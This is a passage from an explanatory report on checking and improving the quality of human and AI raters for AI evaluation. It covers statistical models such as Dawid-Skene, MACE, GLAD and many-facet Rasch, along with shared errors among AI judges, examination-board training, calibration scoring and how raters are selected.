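| Usually gives the opposite answer | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.64 |

A pass mark of 70% would keep only the spammer. But combining answers from five people like the honest rater would give a majority that is right 76% of the time, if they err independently. The over-cautious rater's answers are slightly more informative, because a "safe" from that person is good evidence that the item is safe. Even the last rater's answers are useful if the developer knows to reverse them, whether the cause is sabotage or a misread instruction. A developer with gold items could draw the same distinctions by checking each class separately, but would need enough gold items of each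 class for every rater.

The score measures information, so it can't establish intent. Raykar and Yu's definition of a spammer includes people who don't understand the criteria, and someone who works hard at a task they can't do at all also scores 0.

Their algorithm estimates the labels, removes raters whose answers appear to carry no information, and estimates the labels again. In a simulation with 100 items in which most raters were spammers, it identified almost 90% of the spammers. Fitting the ordinary Dawid and Skene model and then applying a cutoff identified about 40%.

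*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) models guessing directly. Each rater has some probability of making an honest attempt at an item, and otherwise guesses according to a habit, such as always picking the first option. MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) assumes that anyone who tries gets the answer right. This is false, but it keeps the number of unknowns small. An honest rater who is right 65% of the time on evenly balanced two-choice questions is treated as knowing the answer to 30% of them and flipping a coin for the rest, while a pure spammer is treated as knowing none.

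Hovy and colleagues tried this on three sets of crowd labels that already had expert answers, so they could compare each worker's estimated trustworthiness with the worker's real accuracy. The table gives the correlations.

| Task | Raw agreement with others | Average Cohen's kappa | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Which event came first? | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
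| Which sense does a word have? | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

These results come from a version of MACE with a built-in assumption that most raters either make an effort or don't. A plainer version scored only 0.44 on word senses, where almost all raters were right and so were hard to tell apart. The labels improved much less, from 90% correct under majority voting to 93% on the first task and from 93% to 94% on the second. A developer who wants to know which raters are good therefore has reason to use the model even where voting already produces decent labels.

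### Hard items

Under the basic model, a rater who happens to draw difficult items looks worse than a colleague who draws easy ones. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, dealt with this by estimating the difficulty of each item along with the ability of each rater. In their model, known as GLAD, the chance of a correct label is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

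where α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the item is. A rater with α = 1 gets an item right 88% of the time if β = 2 and 62% of the time if β = 0.5. With α = 0 the rater is guessing, and a negative α describes someone who tends to give the opposite answer. The idea comes from item response theory, the statistics behind standardised tests, in which examiners estimate ability and difficulty together. Examiners have an answer key, though, and GLAD works without one.

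Whitehill and colleagues asked 20 Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether smiles in 160 photographs were genuine, which is difficult even for people with training. Labels from their GLAD model matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for majority voting. Modelling difficulty doesn't always improve accuracy, though. On the sentence task, Hovy and colleagues matched the accuracy of an earlier difficulty model without modelling difficulty.

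In GLAD, every rater has a 50% chance of labelling the hardest possible item correctly. The model therefore can't represent an item that most competent people get wrong, such as the friendly reply about tenancy law with an incorrect notice period.

### What agreement conceals

If three raters are each right 80% of the time but always make the same mistakes, the Dawid and Skene model rates all three as perfect and assigns complete certainty to their labels, a fifth of which are wrong. If a housing lawyer joins them and objects to the incorrect notice period, the model counts the objection as the lawyer's error, and adding more raters with the same misconception strengthens that conclusion.

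Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied this problem in pairs of language models that judged whether claims were true. If two judges wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Two independent judges with error rates of 10% and 5% would both accept 0.5% of false claims. If the less accurate judge shares all of the more accurate judge's errors, they would both accept 5%, even though neither judge's accuracy has changed. Gorbett and colleagues also cite Kohli (2026), who found that a panel of nine leading AI judges carried only about two votes' worth of independent information.

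One proposed check is partial but needs no answer key. The developer asks about a claim and its opposite separately, for example "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two judges both accept both statements, they must share an error. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and the check alone could establish that at least 11% were. The check misses judges who consistently hold the same false belief, since they never contradict themselves. A developer could try something similar with people by showing them the same pair of replies twice with the question reversed, but this would also miss false beliefs that raters share and apply consistently.

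Raters who collude, by swapping answers or agreeing to call everything safe, deliberately produce shared errors and look reliable when compared with one another. Daniel and colleagues therefore list the absence of collusion among the marks of a good group. Sabotage by a majority is worse, because if most raters reverse their answers, the data look exactly as they would if those raters were honest and the others were reversing theirs. Passonneau and Carpenter write that the model then "cannot separate the truth from the lies", though they saw no sign of such sabotage in any dataset they had collected.

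Peer prediction is meant to prevent bad answers by tying raters' pay to agreement. In its simplest form, a rater earns a bonus for matching another rater's answer on the same item. That rewards careful work if everyone else is careful, but a group that always answers "safe" earns every bonus. Some designs therefore subtract from the bonus the rate at which two raters' answers match on unrelated items, so a group that always answers "safe" earns no bonus. Raters who coordinate on a visible feature of the items, such as the length of a reply, can still earn one.

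Sometimes raters in the minority have done nothing wrong. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested MACE and other agreement-based filters on two datasets where earlier researchers had used several kinds of quality check to identify spammers. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, had rated 350 conversations for safety. In the other, 207 crowd workers, 40 of them spammers, had answered 16 questions about their working lives. On the safety ratings, MACE and average kappa helped slightly if the researchers removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of raters. On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than leaving everyone in.

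As Fleisig and colleagues removed more people, they lost genuine raters with unusual opinions, and the average rating moved away from that of the genuine group. Most spammers' answers were spread much like everyone else's. Those who stood out gave almost the same answer every time, whereas several of the filters work best against random clicking. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) notes that models that assume one true label per item erase the pattern of disagreement. For questions of taste or opinion, that pattern may be what the developer wanted to learn. Such models also fit continuous ratings poorly. *AGORA* (2026), on combining scores from AI judges, treats the Dawid and Skene model as misspecified when quality varies by degrees.

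Even where the assumptions hold, estimating a rater's confusion matrix requires enough items of each class. If 5% of answers are unsafe, a person who rates 40 sees about two unsafe ones, too few to estimate what share that person would catch. When one class was rare in Raykar and Yu's simulations, majority voting seemed to do better than either statistical model. When each rater labelled only a few items, all three methods produced labels of similar quality.

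### Adding a few gold items

A developer can combine the two approaches by giving the model expert labels for some items and letting it estimate the rest. In the table of five answers, one expert judgment on item 5 resolves the tie. If the expert labels it "unsafe", the model estimates that rater A makes no errors and rater B misses one unsafe answer in three. If the expert labels it "safe", the model estimates that B makes no errors and A wrongly flags one safe answer in three. Each gold item therefore also improves the estimates for other items, because it changes how much weight the model gives the raters' other answers.

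Hovy and colleagues gave MACE the correct answers to some randomly selected items and compared it with majority voting given the same answers. MACE gained more from them, especially when there were only a few. This fits Liu, Steyvers and Ihler's finding that scoring people on all their answers at once takes fewer gold items, provided the model of how people err is right. Gold items can expose a shared misconception about tenancy law only if some of them concern tenancy law.

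*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used such an anchor. Two language models classified comments in software code, and the study used the Dawid and Skene model to combine their classifications, with starting error rates set from 400 human labels. The outputs of two classifiers aren't enough to determine their error rates, for the same reason that raters A and B couldn't settle item 5, so the result depends heavily on those 400 labels and on the built-in expectation that both classifiers are usually right.

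### Recent uses, and AI models as the yardstick

In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There* (2026), Yu, Xiao and colleagues had crowd workers guess from a social media post how long its author would stay in a city. They computed MACE scores for each batch, discarded everything from the lowest-scoring worker, and repeated this until Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.6. The final average alpha was 0.68. Hovy and colleagues had warned against reading much into such a figure. Removing whoever agrees least will always raise agreement, however good that person's work is, and the process has no natural stopping point until only one rater is left. MACE itself keeps every rater and gives the weaker ones less weight.

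Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Features*, compared their raters with an AI model as well as with one another. The raters, most of them master's students, matched phrases in British car adverts to the manufacturer's list of features for that car. Only 108 tasks had answers from more than one person, too few to judge most raters against their peers. The researchers therefore had a Gemini model redo all 5,440 records and scored 44 rater accounts against its answers.

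Ventirozos and colleagues first checked whether the AI model was reliable enough to compare raters against. On a subset of records, the model agreed with people slightly better (a kappa of 0.68) than people agreed with each other (0.64). The two figures came from different samples, so the researchers claimed only that the model was as reliable as one more human rater. They had also decided in advance to flag an account only if it agreed poorly with both the model and its peers. Because human raters had so few records in common, that rule flagged nobody.

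The researchers then removed two accounts based only on the AI comparison. One had a kappa of 0.03 on six records, and the other had 0.23 on 24. When the researchers read all 30 records, they found that both raters had misunderstood the task. For example, one mention of "Alarm" was matched with a power socket and a leather steering wheel. The manual review justifies the removals better than the scores do, since a score from six records is weak evidence.

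Scoring raters against an AI model treats the model's labels as correct and assumes that it applies the instructions as a careful person would. A rater who is right where the model is wrong gets a lower score. A rater who gets harder records may also score lower. Exact agreement with the model was 82% on records where raters had chosen no feature and 14% where they had chosen four or more, although an audit found that most of the disagreements were the raters' mistakes. Gemini models had also helped build the lists raters chose from at an earlier stage, so some of the agreement may reflect a shared starting point.

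*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of how a language model corrects false statements, shows this assumption failing. The researchers first used an AI model as one of two annotators, then replaced it with a person because it applied the five-level scale in a systematically different way. Agreement on that scale rose from a kappa of 0.42 to either 0.45 or 0.54 (the paper gives both figures), but agreement on a yes-or-no version fell from 0.76 to 0.68. The AI annotator had matched a person well on the broad question but did not clearly distinguish the finer grades, so a rater who applied those grades carefully would have agreed with it poorly.

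## The case for training and calibrating raters to a common standard

A rater can understand a chatbot's answer and still score it differently from other raters because they have different ideas of what separates a 3 from a 4. Examination boards met this problem long before AI developers did, since they need many people to mark essays to one standard. They and the psychometricians who advise them hold that most rater error comes from careful people applying different standards, and that an organization can teach them a common one, check whether they keep to it and correct statistically for the differences that remain.

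On this view, a project should keep the rater who noticed the wrong notice period in the tenancy answer but gave more weight to tone, and show that rater a few similar answers with their agreed scores and the reasons for them.

### How examination boards score essays

Details vary between boards, but the usual process has seven steps:

1. Range-finding. A committee of experienced raters scores a sample of real essays, compares results and agrees on a score for each. Where the members can't agree, they revise the scoring guide.
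2. Benchmark responses. The committee picks clear examples of every score and writes a note on each one. Raters consult these while they work.
3. Training. Raters study the guide and the benchmarks, score practice essays and hear why the agreed scores differ from theirs.
4. A qualifying set. Each rater scores a set of essays that already have agreed scores, and must match enough of them to start work.
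5. Seeded responses. Supervisors mix pre-scored essays into the day's work, much as crowdsourcing platforms hide gold items.
6. Second readings. Another rater scores some or all of the essays without seeing the first score. If the two scores are far apart, often by more than one point, a senior rater decides.
7. Retraining. Raters who stray from the standard go back to the benchmarks. If that fails, they stop scoring and someone else rescores their essays.

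Raters who know the subject still need training. ETS (2010), which makes the TOEFL English test, writes that "content knowledge alone is not sufficient", because a rater must also learn the procedure for scoring the particular test or question. Its teams work under a scoring leader, an experienced rater with a record of accurate scoring and the manner of a good mentor.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests US schoolchildren, requires raters to qualify for scoring its longer written questions by scoring two sets of 10 to 12 papers. According to NAEP's *Qualifying Sets*, the papers cover the whole range of scores and include common kinds of answer. For some subjects, they also include strong and weak examples of the same score, such as a high 2 and a low 2. To pass, raters must match the agreed scores exactly on a set percentage of the papers.

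Sets this small have the same weakness as short gold quizzes. If a rater must match the agreed score on 10 of 12 papers, someone who matches 70% of the time in the long run has a 25% chance of passing, or 44% with a second try on another set. Boards therefore rely on later checks as well. NAEP's *Calibration of Scoring Raters* describes "backreading", in which a supervisor reviews essays and the scores raters gave them. From a pool of 300 responses to each new question, the supervisor picks some that raters have scored correctly, and the team scores these to check that it still applies the same standard.

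Second readings can't replace pre-scored essays, since raters who all grow more lenient together will still agree.

### Severity, central tendency, halo and drift

Psychometricians call the regular patterns in a rater's errors "rater effects". Four of them come up most often:

| Effect | What the rater does | How a supervisor can spot it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Gives lower scores than other raters to the same work (leniency is the opposite) | Compare average scores on shared answers |
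| Central tendency | Keeps to the middle of the scale | Compare the spread of scores on shared answers |
| Halo | Lets a general impression, or one strong quality, affect every score | Look for criteria that rise and fall together more than in experts' scores |
| Drift | Becomes stricter or more lenient over time | Compare scores on pre-scored answers from different weeks |

A severe rater does little harm to a comparison of two chatbots if the same person scores both, but a lot if one chatbot's answers go mostly to severe raters. Central tendency makes a good chatbot and a mediocre one look alike. Halo leads raters to give a friendly answer a high mark for accuracy. Drift can make a new model look worse than the old one because raters became stricter between the two tests. A rater's average score can also fall because the answers got worse, so the supervisor needs answers of fixed quality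 to check for drift.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Organizations can correct for severity even when training hasn't removed it. The standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which the psychometrician John Linacre published in 1989. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied it to ratings of AI output. For one rater scoring one answer on one criterion, the model is

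log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ(k)

where

- P(k) is the probability that the rater gives a score of k, and P(k − 1) is the probability of the score one step lower;
- θ is the quality of the answer;
- δ is how hard it is to score well on that criterion (accuracy may be harder than coherence, for example);
- ρ is the rater's severity, with higher values for harsher raters;
- τ(k) is the threshold for score k, meaning the extra difficulty of the step from k − 1 to k.

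The logarithm is the natural one, and it puts all four quantities on a single scale, whose units are called logits.

If raters can only pass or fail an answer, there is one threshold, and the formula gives the chance of a pass as 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ − ρ − τ)). Take a borderline answer, which a rater of average severity (ρ = 0) passes half the time, and a better answer whose quality is two units higher:

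| Rater | Chance of passing the borderline answer | Chance of passing the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Half a unit lenient (ρ = −0.5) | 62% | 92% |
| Average (ρ = 0) | 50% | 88% |
| Half a unit severe (ρ = 0.5) | 38% | 82% |

Over 1,000 borderline answers, the lenient rater would pass about 245 more than the severe one. If a developer sent one chatbot's answers to the lenient rater and another's to the severe rater, the first chatbot would look much better even if the two were equally good. The model adjusts for who gave each score when it estimates θ, so a fail from a lenient rater counts against an answer more than a fail from a severe one.

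The thresholds capture central tendency. Suppose two raters of average severity use a three-point scale of poor, fair and good. The first has thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5, and the second, who usually says "fair", has thresholds of −2 and 2. For an answer with a quality of 1.5 on a criterion of average difficulty, the first rater says "good" 71% of the time and the second only 37% of the time. The second rater is just as reluctant to call a bad answer "poor", so neither is harsher overall. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's version gives each rater their own thresholds, while simpler versions, such as the one in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), use the same thresholds for all raters.

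The model can separate severity from quality only if raters score some of the same answers. If rater A averages 4.2 and rater B averages 3.6, A may be more lenient or may have received better answers. Forty answers scored by both would show whether A is more lenient. Two raters can also be linked through a third who shares answers with each, but if two teams never score anything in common, no calculation can put them on the same scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per answer and overlap across the whole group.

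They tried the model on an OpenAI dataset in which 15 trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including several language models, human writers and a rule that copied each article's first three sentences. When two raters scored the same summary for accuracy, their scores differed by more than one point 23% of the time. An examination board that allows a difference of at most one point would have sent those cases to a senior rater.

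Three of the 15 raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, rater 10, also strongly favored the middle of the scale. T5 had the highest raw average of any language model. After the adjustment, two models that OpenAI had trained on human feedback overtook both T5 and the human-written summaries. Rater 10 had helped score one of these two models.

The new ranking is uncertain because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately to each source of summaries, so a given value of θ may not mean the same for T5 as for the other sources. They did this because a model covering all the sources together could not be estimated, and they call the work a proof of concept. The finding that raters differed in severity and in their use of the scale is firmer than the claim about which summarizer was best.

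The model can also guide retraining. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish propose flagging raters below the 2.5th percentile or above the 97.5th on severity and on central tendency. In a large group this rule always flags someone, even if all the raters are good, so a flag is better treated as a reason to read the rater's work than as proof that the work is poor.

Adjusting scores for severity has limits as a substitute for training. The model assumes that a rater is equally severe with every answer, but Eckes, a researcher on language testing, cites studies in which raters were harsher on some tasks, criteria or test takers than on others. Analysts look for this in the residuals, the gaps between the actual scores and those the model predicted, as in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026). The model also measures severity relative to the group, so an organization needs benchmark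 responses to find out whether all its raters are too lenient. Adjusting for severity also can't correct the mistakes a rater makes because they don't know tenancy law.

Researchers have begun to apply the same model to automatic judges. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) analysed nine language models that rated hate speech and found that they differed systematically from human raters in severity and in how they used the scale. The models' ratings also depended on the order of the questions and on which group a comment targeted. A developer who replaces human raters with a language model therefore still has to check what standard the model applies.

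### What training changes

Early training programmes warned raters against errors such as giving too many high scores. Bernardin and Pence reported in 1980 that such training could make ratings less accurate, because raters learned a new habit, such as spreading out their scores whether or not the work deserved it.

Frame-of-reference training, which Bernardin and Buckley proposed a year later, teaches raters the standard instead. Trainees read the definition of each criterion, discuss behaviour that illustrates different levels, rate a practice example, compare their ratings and hear why the example deserves its score. Examination boards train essay raters in much the same way, though most of the research on this method comes from workplaces, where managers rate employees.

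Two meta-analyses pool the results of studies on rater training. Woehr and Huffcutt's *Rater training for performance appraisal* (1994) compared how four kinds of training affect leniency, halo and two types of accuracy. *Rater training revisited* (2012), by Roch, Woehr and colleagues, updated that work with more than four times as many studies and confirmed that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. Some kinds of accuracy improved more than others, and one of the largest gains was in how well raters' scores on each criterion tracked real differences between the people they rated. Developers need this skill from raters when comparing chatbots.

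*Beyond rating accuracy* (Gorman, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) examines where the gain comes from, using pooled data on 471 students from four studies. About two thirds of the students had 45 minutes of frame-of-reference training, and the rest had a general session of the same length. They all then watched two 15-minute videos of managers meeting a subordinate and rated each manager from 1 to 5 on five criteria and overall. Experts had judged one manager above average and the other below.

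| Source of variation in the ratings | Trained | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Which manager the student was rating | 54.6% | 33.5% |
| Students' differing views of the gap between the managers | 13.0% | 22.8% |
| Remaining variation, including random error | 25.4% | 39.6% |
| Everything else | 7.0% | 4.2% |

More of the variation in the trained students' ratings therefore came from differences between the managers, and less from differences between the students. The two groups differed mainly in how they rated the weaker manager. Trained students gave that manager an average overall rating of 2.67, compared with 2.94 in the control group. The stronger manager averaged 3.86 from trained students and 3.93 from the control group. On the five separate criteria, the trained group's average scores for the weaker manager were about 0.21 points from the experts' scores, compared with about 0.30 for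 the control group.

If this carries over to chatbots, training matters most for catching bad answers, since untrained raters already recognise good ones. But only one video showed a weak manager, so something particular to that video could explain the result. The control group also had no practice video, so practice alone may have produced some of the gain. Training did not reduce halo by the simplest measure, the average correlation between criteria, which was 0.42 among trained students and 0.39 in the control group.

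The trained raters are more accurate only in the sense that their scores are closer to those the experts agreed on, and the training teaches raters to score as those experts do. If the experts overrate confident answers, well-trained raters will reproduce that mistake more closely than untrained ones.

In *The influence of training and experience on rater performance in scoring spoken language* (2016), 20 experienced English teachers scored recordings from the TOEFL speaking test once before training and three times afterwards, with 100 recordings per session. Even before training, their severity and consistency were typical of working raters. Training brought their scores closer to one another and to the reference scores, but the experience they gained afterwards added little. New raters may have more to gain. *Qualifying Essay Readers for an Online Scoring Network (OSN)* (Powers, Kubota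 and colleagues, 1998) compared people's scoring before and after standard training, which had the strongest effect on accuracy among those who had not scored essays before.

Even short training can reduce the influence of a rater's background. In *The effect of training and rater differences on oral proficiency assessment*, 82 untrained people judged 112 recordings of English learners. About 20% of the variation in their scores came partly from their backgrounds and attitudes, above all whether they were native speakers. A brief online training session greatly reduced this influence among a group of especially severe or lenient raters, at least in the short run.

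Differences in severity are harder to remove through training. Lumley and McNamara (1995) studied raters of a spoken English test for health professionals at two training sessions 18 months apart and at a live test afterwards. Eckes cites this study and two others that found differences in severity even after training, and a fourth in which differences between groups of raters lasted for three years. McNamara concluded in 1996 that training should aim to make each rater consistent, and that organizations should "accept variability in stable rater characteristics as a fact of life" and adjust for it. A rater's severity is easy to correct for only if it stays the same from day to day.

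This concession favors combining training with a statistical model over training raters until they all agree. Some differences in standard may not be errors, since two raters may have equally good reasons to weigh tone and accuracy differently.

### Calibrating confidence

Forecasters use "calibration" in another sense. A person has good probability calibration if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are correct. When raters are well calibrated in this sense, a developer can use their stated confidence to identify which items need a second look.

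The most common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts. For yes-or-no outcomes it is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Applied to raters, the event is that their label is correct.

Suppose three raters each label ten two-choice gold items and get seven right:

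| Rater | Stated confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on every item | 0.25 |
| B | 70% on every item | 0.21 |
| C | 100% on four items, all right, and 50% on six, of which three are right | 0.15 |

Rater A's score is (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.25, the same score that someone would get by saying 50% every time. Rater B is perfectly calibrated but doesn't indicate which three labels are wrong. Rater C is also calibrated and scores better by distinguishing reliable labels from guesses, so the developer can send just six items to someone else.

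The Brier score is suitable for feedback and bonuses because raters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating or understating their confidence. But it can only be calculated for items with known outcomes, and ten items are far too few to judge anyone's calibration.

### Cooke's classical model

In a 1991 book, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, set out his "classical model" for combining experts' judgments according to how well they know the limits of their knowledge. It is meant for quantities that nobody can yet measure, such as the failure rate of a new component. An AI developer could use it when asking biologists how much time an AI model's advice would save someone trying to make a toxin.

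Each expert gives three numbers for every quantity: a low value with a 5% chance that the truth lies below it, a middle value with a 50% chance, and a high value with a 95% chance. Mixed in with the questions of interest are seed questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Over many seed questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should divide the true values in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The calibration score is

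1 − F(2N × Σ s × ln(s / p))

Here N is the number of seed questions, p is the expected share of true values in each of the four intervals, s is the share that actually fell there, and the sum runs over the intervals. F is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which converts the mismatch between s and p into a probability. The result is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

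With 20 seed questions, an expert's 90% range should miss the truth about twice. If the misses split evenly between the two ends, and the other true values split evenly around the middle value, the scores are:

| Misses out of 20 | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.0001 |

An expert could avoid misses by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies this score by an information score, which is higher when the ranges are narrower. The product is the expert's weight in the combined forecast. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight, and the analyst normally chooses the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

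Testing the method on the same seed questions that set the weights overstates its performance. Colson and Cooke (2017) therefore repeatedly split the seed questions in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, using 80% to set the weights and the remaining 20% to test them. Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights on a combined measure of calibration and information in 26 of the 33 studies. Their information score was about double that of equal weights, which outweighed their calibration on the test questions being about a quarter lower. Someone mainly worried about overconfidence could reasonably prefer equal weights.

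Robert Clemen had reached a less favourable result in 2008. He left out one seed question at a time in 14 studies, and Cooke's weights did better in nine, a margin that chance could easily produce. Cooke replied that this test is biased against his method, because dropping a question that an expert got badly wrong raises the expert's weight for that question. The objection is sound, but it doesn't show how large the bias was.

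Other criticisms concern the seed questions. The table shows that a few extra misses lower an expert's score steeply, so one or two experts often get almost all the weight, and different seeds could favour others. Good seeds are also hardest to find where experts are most needed, because fields that rely on expert guesses tend to have few known answers.

### Training people to give their own opinion

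Community Alignment, a dataset Meta released to help chatbots serve people with different values, shows what a training phase can check when there is no right answer. For the dataset, 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 comparisons (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). At each turn of a conversation, a person chose the best of four replies. The instructions told them to rely on their personal preferences and ignore what the company might value.

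Training them to a common taste would have defeated the purpose, so the training phase tested whether they followed the procedure. Everyone first completed ten tasks of the same form as the real ones, and could ask questions about them. The company that supplied the raters organized them into groups of 500 from one country and language, which moved on to the real work only after passing two checks:

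- Attention tests made up 9.4% of the training tasks. In these, only one of the four replies had anything to do with the request. If someone asked for a school science essay, the other three might be about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. A group had to pass at least 85% of its tests, and anyone who failed two or more was removed.
- Raters explained every choice in writing. Trained auditors graded the explanations in a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations as high, medium or low quality, and at least 85% had to be medium or better.

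The attention tests measured groups much better than individuals. The 500 people did ten tasks each, and about 470 of those 5,000 tasks were tests, enough to estimate a pass rate precisely. But each person saw less than one test on average, so few could have failed two during training. The written explanations gave more evidence about each person, including whether they had read the replies closely enough to give a reason.

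Zhang and colleagues still used explanations as their main check during the real work, and asked for them on 28% of choices. They removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, pasted in the same text or appeared to have used AI to write their explanations. Over the whole project they removed more than 350 people for failing several checks. All explanations had to be in English, even from people comparing replies in Hindi or Portuguese, so that the same managers could audit raters in every country. A thoughtful rater who wrote English poorly could therefore have received a lower grade than a careless rater who wrote it fluently.

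## The case for choosing people well and trusting them

A developer who needs someone to check replies about tenancy law could hire a housing lawyer, review their past work, and accept their ratings without hiding test questions among the replies. Supporters of this approach think careful selection gives a developer more for its money than checking every answer. Labour researchers and data workers add that hidden tests, unexplained dismissals and low pay cause the careless work that employers then try to catch.

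Checking uses up ratings that could cover more replies. A developer who buys 3,000 ratings and wants three opinions on each reply gets 1,000 replies rated, while one who trusts each rater gets 3,000. Sometimes checking isn't possible. If the housing lawyer is the only person on the project who knows the correct notice period, nobody else can write the gold items or judge the lawyer's ratings. Specialist red teamers are often in the same position, and Amazon chose its testing partners largely for their standing and past work.

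Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, put much of their effort into choosing people to judge whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. They recruited eight German speakers, gave them a test of 50 comments and kept six, who then all labelled the same 200 comments as a pilot. In the main round, one person labelled each of 3,800 comments, and three people labelled each of another 950. Having three people label every comment in the main round would have added 7,600 labels to the 8,150 or so that the six provided.

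An expert who had not seen the six raters' answers then labelled 120 of the comments that several people had rated, and agreed with the majority on 88% of them. But pairs of raters agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.47), so a label from one person is less certain than a majority label. The expert did not check any of the 3,800 comments that had only one rater.

### Ways of choosing people

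| Method | What the developer looks at | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Degrees, licences and job history | Applicants can invent them, and a real degree may have little to do with the task |
| Approval rate | The share of a worker's past tasks that clients accepted | Clients rarely reject anything |
| Work sample | A short piece of the real work, scored by an expert | Luck matters a lot in a short sample |
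| Interview | How the applicant explains their knowledge and reasoning | A fluent speaker may be a poor rater |
| Trial batch | A first set of real tasks, reviewed closely | People may take more care than they will later |
| Approved list | The names of workers who did well before | Good newcomers are not on it, and people on it may become careless |

Companies that recruit many thousands of people can't easily interview them all in person, so some, including the recruiting company Mercor, have an AI system conduct interviews. This is cheap and lets a company ask every applicant similar questions, but it still measures how people talk about the work rather than how they do it.

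### How OpenAI chose its raters in 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI selected the people who helped train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The candidates came from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. OpenAI's researchers judged them in four ways:

1. Candidates marked which prompts and answers contained sensitive material, such as toxic, sexual or political content. The researchers compared these marks with their own.
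2. Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt by quality, and the researchers again compared the results with their own.
3. Candidates wrote replies to sensitive prompts that called for tact, and the researchers scored each reply from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that could cover many groups between them, but could not legally hire people by demographic criteria.

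The researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement on each of the first two tasks and an average of 6 out of 7 on the third, but treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice by judgment. They hired only about 40 people so they could communicate closely with them, and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. To save money, they had just one person judge each comparison in most cases.

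OpenAI's first two tasks were in effect gold items, with the researchers' own opinions as the answer key. So choosing people well still involved testing them, but before they started the job. The method also favoured people who thought like the researchers. The paper acknowledges that the model learned the researchers' preferences as well as the raters', and that the team did not represent everyone the model would affect.

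Even after selection, raters agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. The figures were similar in an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which raters chose the better of two summaries. They agreed with researchers 73% of the time on average, ranging from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85%. The researchers thought much of the noise arose because the comparisons were difficult and subjective.

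Leaving out workers with lower agreement rates did not help, which suggests that checking individuals achieves little when the main difficulty is the task. But taking the majority view of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Even well-chosen raters benefit from a second opinion, which a developer loses by assigning each item to one trusted rater.

### Why approval rates stopped working

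On Mechanical Turk, a client can approve or reject each completed task, and later clients can require a minimum approval rate, often 95%. This lets a developer choose people on their record without testing anyone. The method depends on clients rejecting bad work, and they seldom do. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2022) reports that 49% of researchers using CloudResearch, a service for recruiting Mechanical Turk workers, had never rejected a task. Clients rejected only 0.5% of survey responses across 40 million tasks, while studies of data quality typically find that 8–12% of responses are poor.

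If 10% of responses are poor and clients reject only poor ones, they reject one poor response in 20. A worker who submits only poor responses would then have an approval rate of about 95%, enough to meet the usual requirement.

Clients have understandable reasons for approving almost all submitted work. Many university ethics boards forbid researchers to withhold payment, checking takes time, and a rejection may punish someone who did their best. In *Brexit Means Brexit*, Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026) add that clients fear bad reviews from the workers they reject.

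*Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* (Shimoni and Axelrod, 2025) tested the 95% requirement on workers in 2024. Participants answered a questionnaire that asked everything twice in different words and included five easy checks, such as "Calculate 17 − 12". Workers with approval rates of at least 95% missed many checks and often contradicted themselves, as did workers recruited without any requirement. In a pilot, the strictest combination of checks excluded roughly 80–85% of each group. It excluded almost none of the "Master" workers, whom Amazon selects by monitoring their performance over time.

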